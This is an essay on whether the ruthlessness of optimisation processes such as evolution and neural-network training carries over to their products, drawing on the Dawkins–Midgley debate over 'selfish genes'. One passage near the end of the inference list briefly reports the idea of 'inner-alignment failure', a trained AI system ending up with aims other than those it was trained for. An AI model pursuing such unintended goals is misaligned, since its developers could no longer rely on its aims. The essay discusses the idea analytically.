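# Whether the traits of an optimisation process carry over to what it produces

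## The question and the ideas it rests on

The "Beethoven error" is the primatologist Frans de Waal's name for the assumption that a process and its product must be alike. Beethoven composed in a filthy, chaotic studio in Vienna, but nobody concludes from this that his symphonies must be chaotic too. In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), de Waal complained that people do reason this way about natural selection. They see a pitiless process of elimination and suppose that "it can only have produced cruel and pitiless creatures". In *Distorting Darwinism*, Mäkelä (2021) uses this passage to criticise popular writers who regard all virtue as tactical self-interest.

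The book grew out of lectures at Princeton in November 2003. In those lectures, *Morality and the Social Instincts*, De Waal (2003) had already called the belief a "monumental confusion between process and outcome", since the same merciless elimination has produced both the most competitive animals and the gentlest. He was arguing against what he calls veneer theory, the view that morality is a thin cultural layer over a selfish nature. De Waal blames this view on the Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley, who saw ethics as opposed to nature, though Derksen (2008), in *Perspectives on de Waal's Primates and Philosophers*, objects that Huxley traced conscience to evolved sympathy. *De Waal notes*, university course notes on the book, classes the error as a process/product fallacy.

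The example refutes the claim that a process "can only" produce things that share its traits. One orderly symphony written in a messy room is enough to show that a messy process need not produce messy music, and one kind animal would do the same for natural selection. A harsh process might still make harsh creatures more likely, and the example has no bearing on that. The analogy also has a gap, because the dirt in the studio was never Beethoven's criterion for choosing passages. He kept some and struck out others, and the finished music reflects those choices. A composer who threw away every quiet draft would end up with loud music, however clean the studio was.

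The traits of a process sometimes carry over to what it produces, and the problem is to say when. People infer that traits carry over in markets and in the training of artificial intelligence (AI) as readily as they do in evolution.

### Optimisation processes and their products

An optimisation process repeatedly keeps or strengthens the variants that score higher on some criterion. Its product is whatever gets its features from that process, such as an organism, a firm or an AI system. A carry-over inference is an argument that the product has a trait because the process has it. The Beethoven error is an example.

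Natural selection is the standard example of an optimisation process. The geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), some variants leave more offspring than others (differential fitness), and offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that cause this difference (heredity). When all three hold, the variants that reproduce better tend to become more common, even if nobody intends it.

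A numerical example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose half the microbes in a dish are type A and half are type B, offspring always have their parent's type, and A leaves 1.1 descendants for every one that B leaves. After one generation, A's share is 1.1 out of 2.1, or about 52%. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so after fifty generations it is about 117 to 1, and A makes up over 99% of the dish. Now suppose there is no heredity, and a coin toss decides each new microbe's type. A still out-reproduces B in every generation, but its offspring are as likely to be B as A, so A stays at about half.

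The criterion of natural selection is fitness, which means expected reproductive success, so differences due to chance don't count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* contrasts two pairs of plants. In one pair, one genotype produces more flowers, pollen and seeds than the other because of how it grows, which is selection. In the other pair, the two genotypes would do equally well in the same soil, but chance scatters more seeds of one onto ground full of lead. That genotype leaves fewer offspring, though it is no less fit.

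The training of a neural network looks quite different and still meets the definition. A neural network is a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers, the weights, of which a big language model has many billions. Training usually starts from random weights. The network receives an example, say the opening of a sentence, and produces a guess at the next word. A scoring rule, the loss, measures how bad the guess was. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The training program moves every weight a small step down its slope:

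new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

It then repeats this with more examples until the guesses are good. The "variants" are networks whose weights differ slightly from those of the present one, and each correction moves to a variant that scores better on the examples just seen. The process involves no breeding or death, and its criterion is the training score.

Trial-and-error learning falls between the two. The psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect holds that animals tend to repeat behaviour that succeeded and drop behaviour that didn't. ProSocial World's *What We Make and Do Can Evolve with No End in Sight* treats this as another mechanical process of variation and selection, as blind to its results as Darwin's. Developers of language models use something similar after the word-guessing stage. The model tries answers, and the developers score them and strengthen whatever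 led to high scores.

### What "ruthless" can refer to

Someone who calls evolution ruthless could have its manner in mind, or its criterion, or the conditions under which the variants meet.

The manner of a process is how it works, for instance by killing, wastefully, or without foresight. Darwin was complaining mainly about manner when he wrote to the botanist Joseph Hooker of the "clumsy, wasteful, blundering low and horridly cruel works of nature", a line that Barash (2020) quotes with approval in *Just Because It's Natural Doesn't Mean It's Good*. Extinction shows how great the waste is. At least 99.9% of the species that ever lived are extinct, according to Lewontin (1978) in *Adaptation*. About two million species are alive today, which implies that some two billion have existed since the start of the Cambrian period.

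According to Barash, the only criterion in natural selection is whether a tactic enhances fitness, and it makes no difference whether the tactic is morally good or fair. Calling this criterion ruthless means that nothing else counts, but it doesn't imply that anyone gets hurt. In the dish of microbes above, A could take over simply by dividing faster, while every B lived out its full span undisturbed.

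The conditions also matter: whom the variants meet, how often, whether they are kin or strangers, and whether there are enough resources for all of them. Darwin borrowed from Malthus the assumption that populations grow relentlessly, which makes the competition for food much fiercer. *Fodor's Folly*, a commentary on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's attack on natural selection, points out that this assumption doesn't always hold and that the theory doesn't need it.

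Barash expresses the criterion, a gene's success, as a fraction, with copies of that gene on top and copies of its rivals underneath. A creature can raise the fraction by increasing the top or reducing the bottom, and most creatures, most of the time, find it easier to increase the top. But among lions, langur monkeys and chimpanzees, a male who displaces the dominant male often kills the nursing infants that are not his own. Their mothers then stop producing milk and become available to mate with him. The same criterion favours nest-building in birds, so the behaviour it favours depends heavily on the conditions. Among these mammals, killing raises the fraction because the infants are unrelated to the newcomer and their nursing keeps the mothers from mating.

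Writers on evolution often run these senses together. Thiessen, in *Trying to Go Beyond Genes*, calls natural selection "an indifferent process" and, two sentences later, "a ruthless sorting", and compares it to a sieve for sand. The comparison helps separate the senses, because a sieve's manner is mechanical and its criterion is grain size. The grains that fall through are small, so the criterion shows up in the product, but the ruthlessness attributed to the process does not.

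An optimisation process can also have a gentle manner and a narrow criterion. Training a neural network, for example, is done by arithmetic and kills nothing, but its criterion can be as narrow as fitness.

### Making, composing and describing

People often defend or attack inferences from the traits of an optimisation process to the traits of its product by saying that the two are "at different levels". This phrase can mean several things, and each meaning needs its own kind of evidence.

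*The Ape that Understood the Universe*, a book on the evolution of mind and culture, contrasts something low with something high twice in one passage. It describes humans as creatures designed by a "cruel, amoral process" who nonetheless invent moral codes, and a few lines later as "clusters of chemical reactions that contemplate deep truths". The chemical reactions in the second contrast are part of a person, but natural selection, the process in the first, is not.

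Selection is a process, and human beings are one of its products. Some traits of a process carry over to its product and others don't. When a foundry casts a bell, the bronze goes into the mould at around 1,000 °C, but the bell is soon cold. The shape of the mould carries over almost perfectly. Heat and shape were both traits of the casting, and only knowledge of how casting works, not logic alone, can show which of them the bell will keep. An inference from process to product therefore needs a mechanism that would carry over the particular trait in question. Dawkins, in *There Is Grandeur in This View of Life*, credits the "famine and death" of Darwin's war of nature with producing nervous systems able to appreciate the world. Famine alone doesn't explain how that ability arose, so it needs a further explanation, just as the bell's shape does.

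Composing is the relation of part to whole. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, selection can act at several levels of a nested hierarchy, with genes in organisms, organisms in populations and populations in species. In composing, the part and the whole exist at the same time, and whether a property carries over depends on the property. A colony's weight is the sum of its ants' weights, so 10,000 ants of 5 milligrams each make a colony of 50 grams. Each ant has six legs, but the colony does not. For most interesting properties, such as whether a colony can defend its nest, one has to know how the parts fit together.

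Describing is the relation between a fine and a coarse account of the same thing. For ten moths in a box, a fine description lists each moth by name with its colour, and a coarse one says that six are dark. Treating many fine-grained states as one in this way is called coarse-graining, and 210 different fine descriptions fit the statement "six are dark". Counting the dark moths in the fine description gives the coarse one, but someone who knows only that six are dark cannot tell whether a given moth is. This relation involves no causation and no joining of parts into a whole. The biologist's distinction between evolution within a species and evolution across many species is partly a difference between fine and coarse description. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* says that one can "zoom in" and "zoom out" continuously, so the divide is less sharp than one between two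 distinct levels in nature.

The three claims are easy to mix up. The remark that people are "selfish at the level of the gene but kind at the level of the person", which echoes Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene", could be making any of them. It could mean that competition among genes built kind people, that kind people contain selfish parts, or that the same kind act looks selfish when an observer counts gene copies and ignores motives. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. A mechanism would support the claim about making, while the claim about parts needs an account of how genes combine in a body, and the claim about descriptions needs a translation from one vocabulary into the other.

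### The inferences to test

"Does the ruthlessness of evolution carry over to its products?" is then several questions. These are the carry-over inferences that people most often draw:

- The process kills and wastes, so its products are cruel.
- The process rewards only reproduction, or only a score, so its products want only reproduction, or only the score.
- The process rewards only success by its criterion, so its products will harm others whenever harm brings such success, whatever they may want or feel.
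- The variants met as rivals, so the products are hostile to rivals.
- The process has no concern for anyone, so its products have none.

Each argument has a strong form, in which the product must have the trait, and a weaker form, in which the process makes the trait more likely. De Waal's example refutes the strong form of the argument from killing to cruelty. The weaker forms are harder to dismiss, and careful people usually mean them.

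Much thinking about human nature relies on these inferences. According to The Guardian's *My bright idea*, most popular accounts of evolution stress the selfishness of the process and claim that individuals "are driven by a blind urge to thrive at the expense of others". Such accounts infer the individual's traits directly from those of the process. Barash is more careful. He suggests that insofar as evolution has given people tendencies "callously indifferent" to anything but their own and their genes' advancement, they should deliberately act against them. De Waal (2005), in *The empathic ape*, gives nearly the opposite advice. He argues that people evolved to pass on their genes but do it by sticking together, and that societies should build on that nature. He tells of a couple raised on Israeli kibbutzim that had separated children from their parents. The couple were relieved that the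 kibbutzim had since given up the practice, because having one's children close "just feels right". Barash and de Waal agree that natural selection is pitiless, but they disagree about which tendencies people have, which can't be settled by the pitilessness of the process.

The inferences serve as predictions about AI systems and other future agents. *Book Review*, a forum post on a later book of de Waal's, presents a kind of altruism in primates as an "inner-alignment failure", AI researchers' term for a trained system that ends up with aims other than the criterion that trained it. On this reading, human kindness is evidence against inferring a product's aims from what the process rewards. It also gives developers reason to doubt that they can instil a goal by rewarding it. Developers can change the process, which nobody could do for human evolution, but which change would help depends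 on which inference holds. If cruelty came from the manner of a process, gradient training would give little cause for worry. If it comes from the criterion, developers should look hardest at what they score. If it comes from the conditions, they should look hardest at whom their systems compete with and over what.

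## What "selfish", "ruthless" and "indifferent" mean of a process, a gene and a mind

The carry-over argument "Genes are selfish, and genes build people, so people are selfish" uses "selfish" in two senses. The premise describes an effect, that a gene gets copied at the expense of its rivals, but most readers take the conclusion to describe a motive, that a person cares about nobody else. Philosophers call this equivocation, and it makes an argument fail even when the premise is true. "Ruthless" and "indifferent" can shift in meaning in the same way. Philosophers and a biologist argued, sometimes angrily, over the shift in "selfish" in the journal *Philosophy* between 1978 and 1983.

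### The quarrel over selfish genes

The quarrel began with *The Selfish Gene*, in which Dawkins (1976) treated natural selection as competition between genes, or more exactly between alleles, the alternative versions of a gene that can occupy the same place on a chromosome. He defined "altruistic" and "selfish" by effects alone. An entity is altruistic if it behaves so as to increase another's welfare at the expense of its own, and selfish if it does the opposite, where "welfare" means chances of survival. He stressed that these definitions are "behavioural, not subjective".

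By then the reader has met several sentences that suggest something else. The book says to expect "ruthless selfishness" in a successful gene, and that this "will usually give rise to selfishness in individual behaviour". The word "usually" makes this the weaker form of the inference. About a page later, the book comes close to the strong form, that "anything that has evolved by natural selection should be selfish", and treats any true altruism as a puzzle to explain. Its best-known advice appears between these two passages: "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish." Generosity is a trait of character, so the advice makes little sense unless "selfish" refers to character too.

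The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1978), in *The Law of the Jungle*, recommended the book to his colleagues and retold its story of birds plagued by dangerous ticks. No bird can reach the top of its own head, so each needs another to groom it. "Suckers" groom every bird, "cheats" accept grooming but never return it, and "grudgers" groom strangers and past helpers but refuse any bird that has cheated them. Each strategy is an inherited tendency. If there are only suckers and cheats, the cheats take over, because they get groomed without doing any grooming. If grudgers start above a certain share of the population, they eventually win, because the cheats run out of suckers.

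Mackie began by saying that the animals' conscious motives were not at issue. By the end he called the suckers saints, likened their strategy to the advice of Socrates and Jesus to return good for evil, and found some support in the model for Nietzsche's low opinion of Christian morality. He did warn against applying biological models directly to human life. But a sucker in the model is only a bird that grooms any other bird, and nothing in the model corresponds to a saint's forgiveness of people who have wronged him.

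In *Gene-juggling* (1979), Mary Midgley replied to Dawkins that genes "cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous", because self-interest requires a self and DNA contains none. She also thought his model of "suckers" and "grudgers" was a poor guide to real animals, which groom their friends and relations rather than everybody. Jane Goodall had described chimpanzees that, after being attacked, followed the attacker with a hand held out for a reassuring touch, which neither a sucker nor a grudger would do. Midgley's most important objection was that Dawkins could get from "genes are selfish" to "people are selfish" only if genes had conscious motives, which everyone agrees they don't.

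Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, accused Mary Midgley of ignoring his definition of selfishness and altruism. An oak tree has no emotions and can't calculate, but he would call it altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so spared nearby saplings from harmful shade. A biologist could then work out when selection would favour such a tree, for instance when the saplings were close relatives. He pointed out that nobody objects when physicists say that particles have "charm". He also denied inferring that people are selfish from the selfishness of genes. Even if genes did have a selfish emotional nature, he argued, it wouldn't follow that human beings had one, and he doubted that they did.

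One remark in Dawkins's reply supports the other side. He said that anyone who wrote about a "selfish elephant" would have to state repeatedly which sense of the word they meant, because elephants may well have selfish feelings. He thought genes didn't need this clarification. But "we are born selfish" is about people, who certainly have selfish feelings, so by his reasoning it does need it.

Midgley's second article, *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism* (1983), apologised for her tone and put the case better. She argued that sentences about selfish genes make sense in the everyday meaning of "selfish" and sound like familiar cynical remarks about human nature, whereas nobody misreads the physicist's "charm" because sentences about charming quarks make no sense in the everyday meaning. A technical sense ought to narrow the ordinary one, she said, but this one leaves out motive, which is central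 to the ordinary meaning. She thought "self-replicating" or "competitive" would have worked instead. Dawkins had also claimed that, given biologists' definitions of certain words, people are literally "survival machines". Midgley replied that he had defined "gene" and "selfish" but not "machine", "vehicle" or "blindly programmed", the words that do most to make people sound helpless.

Dawkins was right that once a writer has defined "selfish", "this gene is selfish" is a claim that evidence can support or refute. Midgley's first article did misread his theory of selection as a theory of emotions, but she correctly objected that his book didn't keep to its own definition. If "selfish" has the defined sense throughout, the conclusion of the argument from selfish genes to selfish people is only that people tend to act in ways that raise their own chances of survival at others' expense. Mackie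 gave this weaker conclusion some support, as a claim about behaviour, by pointing out that an animal's genes are more certain to be in its own body than in anyone else's. If "selfish" means caring only about oneself, the argument fails because its premise is false of genes.

Dawkins later backed away from much of this. In his introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition of *The Selfish Gene* (2006), he called "born selfish" misleading and asked readers to mentally delete that sentence and others like it. He also expressed regret about the title and a preference for "the immortal gene", as Veit (2021) notes in *Agential thinking*. Oxford University Press reprints the introduction in the fiftieth-anniversary edition.

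In *The Selfish Gene Revisited*, a 2016 epilogue reprinted as an article, Dawkins (2017) still says that genes are selfish in the book's sense. He says they are also cooperative, because selection favours those that do well in the company of the other genes they are likely to meet in a body. Science and Culture Today's *For Dawkins, a Second Sour Publishing Anniversary* (2026), an article hostile to Dawkins, approvingly quotes the science writer Philip Ball, who has asked what a metaphor can explain if its opposite works equally well. Both words can apply because they describe different relations. An allele competes with rival versions for its own place on the chromosome and cooperates with genes at other places. A reader has to know some genetics to see this, which rather supports Midgley's complaint about the vocabulary. The vocabulary has lasted all the same. Tanghe (2025), in *The Selfish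 Gene at 50*, considers the book a millstone as well as a milestone, partly because its original theory has stayed so influential when most new theories develop beyond their first statement.

### Altruism in effect and altruism in motive

Distinguishing two kinds of altruism removes most of the confusion. Evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, regardless of motive. Psychological altruism is wanting another's welfare for its own sake, whatever the effect on fitness. Midgley meant psychological altruism when she wrote that the aim of an altruistic act is to help the other person and that one's own disadvantage "forms no part of the idea". Following the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, she added that enjoying helping a friend does not make the help an act of self-love.

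A cost to the actor is therefore essential to evolutionary altruism and irrelevant to the psychological kind, and with the aim it is the other way round. All four combinations are possible:

| | The actor wants another's welfare for its own sake | The actor has no such desire |
|---|---|---|
| **The act lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's** | A childless young man drowns while saving a stranger's child, because he wants the child to live | A worker bee stings a honey robber and dies, which protects the colony's food |
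| **The act does not do this** | Someone gives a friend contraceptives, out of concern for her happiness | A gull swallows a neighbour's chick while the neighbour is away fishing |

The example of giving a friend contraceptives comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. The gift may be as kind as any other, but if the contraceptives work, the friend will have fewer children, so the giver has not raised the friend's fitness. The bee and the gull are Dawkins's examples, and the bee belongs in the right-hand column only if we assume that bees have no desires about one another's welfare.

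Whether parental care counts as altruism depends on the definition. Many ground-nesting birds will limp away from a fox with one wing held out as if broken, which draws the fox away from the chicks. Dawkins counts this as altruism because he defines altruism by its effect on chances of survival, and the parent risks its own. It usually isn't altruism if the measure is fitness, because a parent's surviving chicks count towards its fitness. A human mother who takes a similar risk out of love is altruistic in the psychological sense but not in the evolutionary one. A biologist who says that her behaviour "is not really altruism" may be right about fitness, but that is no evidence that she doesn't act out of love. Whether people have such motives is a question for psychology.

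### Two ways of not caring

People use "indifferent" both for a rock that falls on a hiker and for a walker who sees him lying on the path and goes on by. Neither has any concern for him, but the walker has a mind, understands that the man is hurt and could care about it. The rock has no attitudes of any sort, so only the walker's indifference is a fault of character.

Natural selection is indifferent only in the sense that a rock is, since it has no mind with which to care about the organisms that lose out. Its lack of concern does not imply that its products lack concern too. Natural selection also has no eyesight, yet it has produced animals that see. A process can produce an ability it does not have, provided that the ability helps by the criterion the process selects for.

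More informatively, "indifferent" can mean that a result does not depend on something. A thermostat is indifferent to the colour of the wallpaper. Natural selection is indifferent to suffering in much this way, since an animal's pain affects the spread of its genes only if it changes how well the animal survives or breeds. This supports the modest prediction that if a kind of concern makes no difference to reproduction, selection will not favour it, and it will appear, if at all, as a side effect of something else.

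But concern often does make a difference. Dawkins gives the example of maternal care, where genes that make mothers neglect their infants tend to end up in dead infants. Suppose that attentive mothers raise three young out of four, neglectful mothers raise one out of four, and daughters take after their mothers. Soon nearly all mothers will be attentive, although the process itself is not attentive to anybody. So a criterion with no place for kindness can favour kind behaviour, though we can't tell from these figures whether the mothers act from affection or by reflex.

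### Three things called ruthless

"Ruthless" can refer to the harm that something does, to persistence in pursuing a goal, or to a disregard for others. A tyrant often shows all three, but they can occur separately. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain for their patients' own good. A mathematician can pursue a proof single-mindedly for ten years and hurt no one. A driver who reads messages at the wheel disregards everyone else on the road without pursuing any goal very persistently.

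Natural selection involves a great deal of harm, though it can also work without any, as with the microbes in the dish. It is persistent only in the sense that it continues as long as Lewontin's three conditions hold. Pursuing a goal requires more than this. A chess program compares possible moves by whether they lead to a win, so when one attack fails, it calculates another. Natural selection makes no such comparison. If no variant arises that could cope with a new disease, selection does not search for one, and the population may die out.

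Disregard is the sense that matters most to people who worry about human nature, and it fits the process worst. Darwin wrote of "remorseless struggle", as Midgley observes, but remorselessness in the full sense is a determined callousness, and only a creature capable of remorse can have it. A predator treats its prey simply as meat, and its movements show neither anger nor cruelty. When a robin drives off an intruder, "he just wants the place clear", in Midgley's words. He has not weighed the other bird's claims, foreseen that it will starve and decided in his own favour.

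She may be asking for too much, since the driver with the phone disregards the pedestrians without having weighed anybody's claims. But he knows that there are pedestrians and that cars kill them, so he could have thought about them. The robin probably couldn't have thought about others in this way.

The argument "evolution is ruthless, so people are ruthless" usually takes "ruthless" to mean harm in the premise and disregard in the conclusion. If the word means harm in both places, the argument is at least consistent, and the question becomes when harming others brought reproductive success and how that shaped behaviour. If it means disregard in both places, the premise is false. The argument also fails if "ruthless" means persistent in pursuing a goal, because a wolf tracking a deer has a goal and natural selection doesn't. The wolf's persistence has to be explained by what hunting did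 for wolves.

### Treating organisms, and selection, as agents

Biologists still talk about what genes "want" and what plants are "trying" to do, and sometimes they learn from it. Veit defines this habit, agential thinking, as modelling an entity or process as if it were making a choice to achieve a goal. In a 2018 book, the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two kinds: the first treats a product of selection, typically an organism, as an agent, and the second treats selection itself as one, the "Mother Nature" who designs and chooses. Okasha defends the first kind, within limits, and rejects the second.

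A cactus illustrates the first kind. The philosopher Robert Wilson, in a review that shares the title of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, writes that one can think of the cactus as an agent whose goal is to survive, and of its spines as part of its strategy against animals that would eat it. The cactus has no thoughts, but the description works because the spines evolved by protecting the plant's ancestors, which left more descendants as a result. If its other features have similar histories, a botanist who asks what each is for will usually get a useful answer.

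Talk of Mother Nature has no such backing, and it encourages the false belief that selection steers organisms towards ever higher fitness. Okasha, as Wilson reports, finds no general theoretical reason to think that selection maximises fitness. Mackie's birds can show how it may do the reverse. Suppose that being groomed is worth 10 units of fitness and grooming another bird costs 1, and let *p* be the share of suckers in a population of suckers and cheats:

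sucker's gain = 10*p* − 1

cheat's gain = 10*p*

average gain = 9*p*

A cheat is always 1 unit ahead of a sucker, so cheats spread and *p* falls. The average falls with it, from 9 when every bird is a sucker to 0 when every bird is a cheat. Selection favours the fitter birds at each step, yet all the birds end up worse off than the suckers were at the beginning. An agent trying to make well-adapted birds would not have done this.

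For Okasha, even an organism counts as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its different traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. Some plants partly fail this test because genes in their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, stop them from producing working pollen. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through their seeds and not their pollen, so a mitochondrial gene is passed on just as much when pollen fails, and more if the plant then makes more seeds. Genes in the cell's nucleus are passed on through both seeds and pollen, so the change can reduce how much they are passed on. The sterility is therefore puzzling as an adaptation of the whole plant, but makes sense once we see that it benefits the mitochondrial genes.

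Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. One could just as well say that the plant tolerates its sterility, and human beings are agents despite much inner conflict. This is a fair objection to using unity of purpose as a strict test, but the condition is still useful as a measure, because describing an organism in terms of goals predicts its features better the more its parts have evolved towards the same result.

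When Okasha says that a cactus can have a goal, "goal" also has a thin sense, based on facts about ancestry and adaptation rather than psychology. Saying that organisms have fitness as their goal can be a sound way to describe how their traits evolved. But the claim that people want to maximise their fitness is about desires, and it needs evidence about desires. Inferring the second claim from the first relies on a change in the meaning of "goal", like the earlier change in the meaning of "selfish".

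### Darwinian paranoia

Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher of biology, thinks that agential thinking can mislead even professionals. In a 2009 book, which Veit quotes, he adopts Richard Francis's phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to explain every evolutionary outcome by "reasons, plots, and strategies". He admits that the habit can help, but he worries that it draws on the mental abilities people use to deal with one another, which are powerful and hard to switch off. In his view, people who have explained a trait by an agenda will be reluctant to accept an explanation without one.

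People readily attribute motives to things that have none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults an animated film in which two triangles and a circle moved in and out of a large square. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions and goals. Readers are likely to attribute motives to "selfish" genes too, however an author defines the word.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had defended this way of thinking for decades, was not persuaded. He calls it the intentional stance: one treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett thinks the stance needs no justification beyond successful predictions. He complained that Godfrey-Smith had produced no "parade of Bad Examples", no biologists whom the habit had led into fruitless research, and he called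 the charge of paranoia a brilliant stroke of propaganda. He also rejected a sharp line between real and merely apparent goals, since in his view a thermostat and a person differ only in complexity and sophistication.

Even if that last claim is true, and "selfish" therefore has one meaning that applies in different degrees, it gives little support to the inference from selfish genes to selfish people. Things that differ in degree can still have different properties, as an ocean has tides and a puddle doesn't. Evidence that a gene has goals in the thermostat's sense is no evidence of what a person wants.

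Veit tries to supply the bad examples, and the best of them concerns the word "cheat". The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* normally floats in broth as single cells. Mutants arise that produce a sticky glue, which is a burden to them but keeps them joined to their daughter cells. They form a mat across the surface, where they can get oxygen. Further mutants then stop making the glue while still getting the oxygen. These cells, the "cheats", multiply until the mat weakens and collapses. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested in 2010 that the cheats might serve the group as a means of reproduction, because a cell without glue can leave a doomed mat and found another. The usual view is that a group can thrive only if it suppresses them. Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 by comparing a life cycle that used the cheats with one that purged them, and the groups that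 used them achieved higher fitness.

The result shows that "cheat" was a bad name for what these cells can do. A case in another bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, also supports this. A strain that could survive starvation only by exploiting others later mutated into a new type that did very well without them. The result is weaker evidence that the name held researchers back. Veit infers this from how obvious the idea looks in hindsight, but plenty of ideas look obvious in hindsight even when no misleading word delayed them. The biologist Corina Tarnita recommends replacing "cooperator" and "cheat" with "producer" and "non-producer" when describing such cells. These terms leave open whether a cell that makes no glue harms the group.

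## When a property holds of both parts and wholes, or of both fine and coarse descriptions

Keeping "selfish" to one meaning throughout an argument prevents equivocation, but the word could still be true of genes and false of the people who contain them. A cat, for example, is big enough to see, although none of its atoms are. The fallacy of composition is concluding that a whole has a property because its parts have it, when the property doesn't carry over. The fallacy of division is the same mistake made from the whole to its parts. Aristotle discussed both, but Maurice Finocchiaro complains in *The Fallacy of Composition* (2015) that theorists have studied composition little and often carelessly conflate it with division.

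"People consist of selfish genes, so people are selfish" is an argument by composition. A critic who replies that people are often kind, so their genes can't be selfish, is arguing by division. Both arguments are faulty, but many arguments of this form are sound. For example, if every part of a chair is wooden, the chair is wooden.

### Which properties pass between parts and wholes

In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), the philosopher Nelson Goodman sorted predicates, which are expressions that ascribe properties, by how they apply to parts and wholes. A predicate is "dissective" if, whenever it is true of a thing, it is true of every part of that thing. "Weighs less than a tonne" is dissective, since no part of a 900-kilogram car can weigh a tonne. A predicate is "expansive" if, whenever it is true of a thing, it is true of every whole that includes that thing, as with "weighs more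 than a tonne". A predicate is "collective" if, whenever it is true of two things separately, it is true of the two together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Mass Expressions* describes two similar properties that people have proposed as typical of nouns like "water". These are cumulative reference (water added to water is water) and distributive reference (part of some water is water, at least until one reaches single atoms).

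"Contains something selfish" is expansive, so if even one gene is selfish, the person who carries it contains something selfish. This would be equally true of a saint, so it doesn't show that the person is selfish. "Is selfish" is a different predicate, and we can't tell in advance from Goodman's classes which of them it belongs to.

*The fallacies of composition and division*, by the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst, proposes a test for whether a property transfers between parts and whole. A property is absolute if one can establish it by examining the thing alone, and relative if it involves a comparison with other things or with a standard. It is structure-dependent if it depends on how the parts fit together. Under the test, a property transfers only if it is absolute and does not depend on structure. "White" meets both conditions, so a white chair has white legs.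 "Triangular" is absolute but depends on structure, since the same four triangles can make up a large triangle or a rectangle. "Poisonous" also depends on structure, because sodium and chlorine are both poisonous but together make table salt. "World-class" meets neither condition, because football teams are judged by a different standard from players, and eleven stars may play badly together.

The rule permits the transfer of mass, because the mass of an everyday object is absolute and doesn't depend on how the object was assembled. But only the property of having mass carries over, and the amounts must be added up, as with the ants in a colony. The rule is also too strict, because it excludes comparisons such as "weighs less than this car", which passes safely from any whole to its parts. Goodman's classes capture this because they treat the two directions separately.

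The inference from light parts to a light whole fails because the standard of comparison changes. A machine built from 2,000 one-kilogram parts weighs two tonnes. Each part may be light for a machine part, while the whole is extremely heavy for a photocopier but light for a combine harvester. The total mass is easy to calculate, but whether it counts as light depends on what it is compared with.

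Selfishness fails both tests, even in Dawkins's sense, which concerns only effects. It is comparative, because it sets the actor's gain against someone else's loss, and it depends on who interacts with whom. Suppose four pickpockets each steal £10 a day from whoever is standing nearest. If they stand in a ring, each robs the next, so the gang gains nothing. If they spread out through a crowd, the gang gains £40 a day at the crowd's expense. Each man steals in both cases, but the gang profits from other people's losses only in the second. Conversely, soldiers who would share their last ration with one another can form an army that burns villages.

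An allele competes with other versions of its gene, but any rivals a person has are other people, who share nearly all of his DNA. So an allele can gain on its rivals without one person gaining on another.

A comparison that holds between individuals can also reverse between whole groups. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst point out that an elephant eats more than a mouse, but it doesn't follow that all elephants together eat more than all mice, because there are far more mice. In a related reversal, helpers do worse than non-helpers within every group but better overall. This matters to the theory of how helping evolves when it puts the helper at a disadvantage.

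### When it is safe to merge states

A coarse description can be perfectly true and still leave out what one needs in order to predict what happens next. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, compare two routes to a prediction. One can let the detailed system run for a step and then summarise it, or summarise it first and apply a rule that uses only the summary. The coarse description is self-contained if some such rule makes the two routes agree for every detailed state:

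summary of (the next fine state) = coarse rule applied to (summary of the present fine state)

They reserve the word "level" for descriptions that meet this condition, at least approximately. By that standard, many things that people call levels aren't.

The condition is easiest to check in a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell used an invented climate, the Land of Oz, with these chances for tomorrow's weather:

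| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Rain and snow can be merged into "bad weather". From either one, the chance of sun tomorrow is 1/4 and the chance of more bad weather is 3/4, so it makes no difference which of them today's bad weather was. Merging sun and rain into "no snow" doesn't work, because the chance of snow tomorrow is 1/2 after sun and 1/4 after rain. A Markov chain is "lumpable" if merging its states into groups gives another Markov chain, with the same fixed transition probabilities however it starts. Kemeny and Snell proved that this happens exactly when, for any two groups, every state in the first has the same total probability of moving into the second.

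Now take animals that are either "calm" or "wary", and merge both states into "peaceful". If a calm animal and a wary one each attack with probability 0.1 on a given day, peaceful animals attack at a rate of 0.1 whatever the mixture, and the merged state has a definite rate. Suppose instead that wary animals attack with probability 0.5. For an even mixture the rate is

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3

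and for a mixture of 90% calm and 10% wary it is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14

Both groups of animals are "peaceful", but one is more than twice as dangerous as the other, so the coarse description leaves out the property that mattered.

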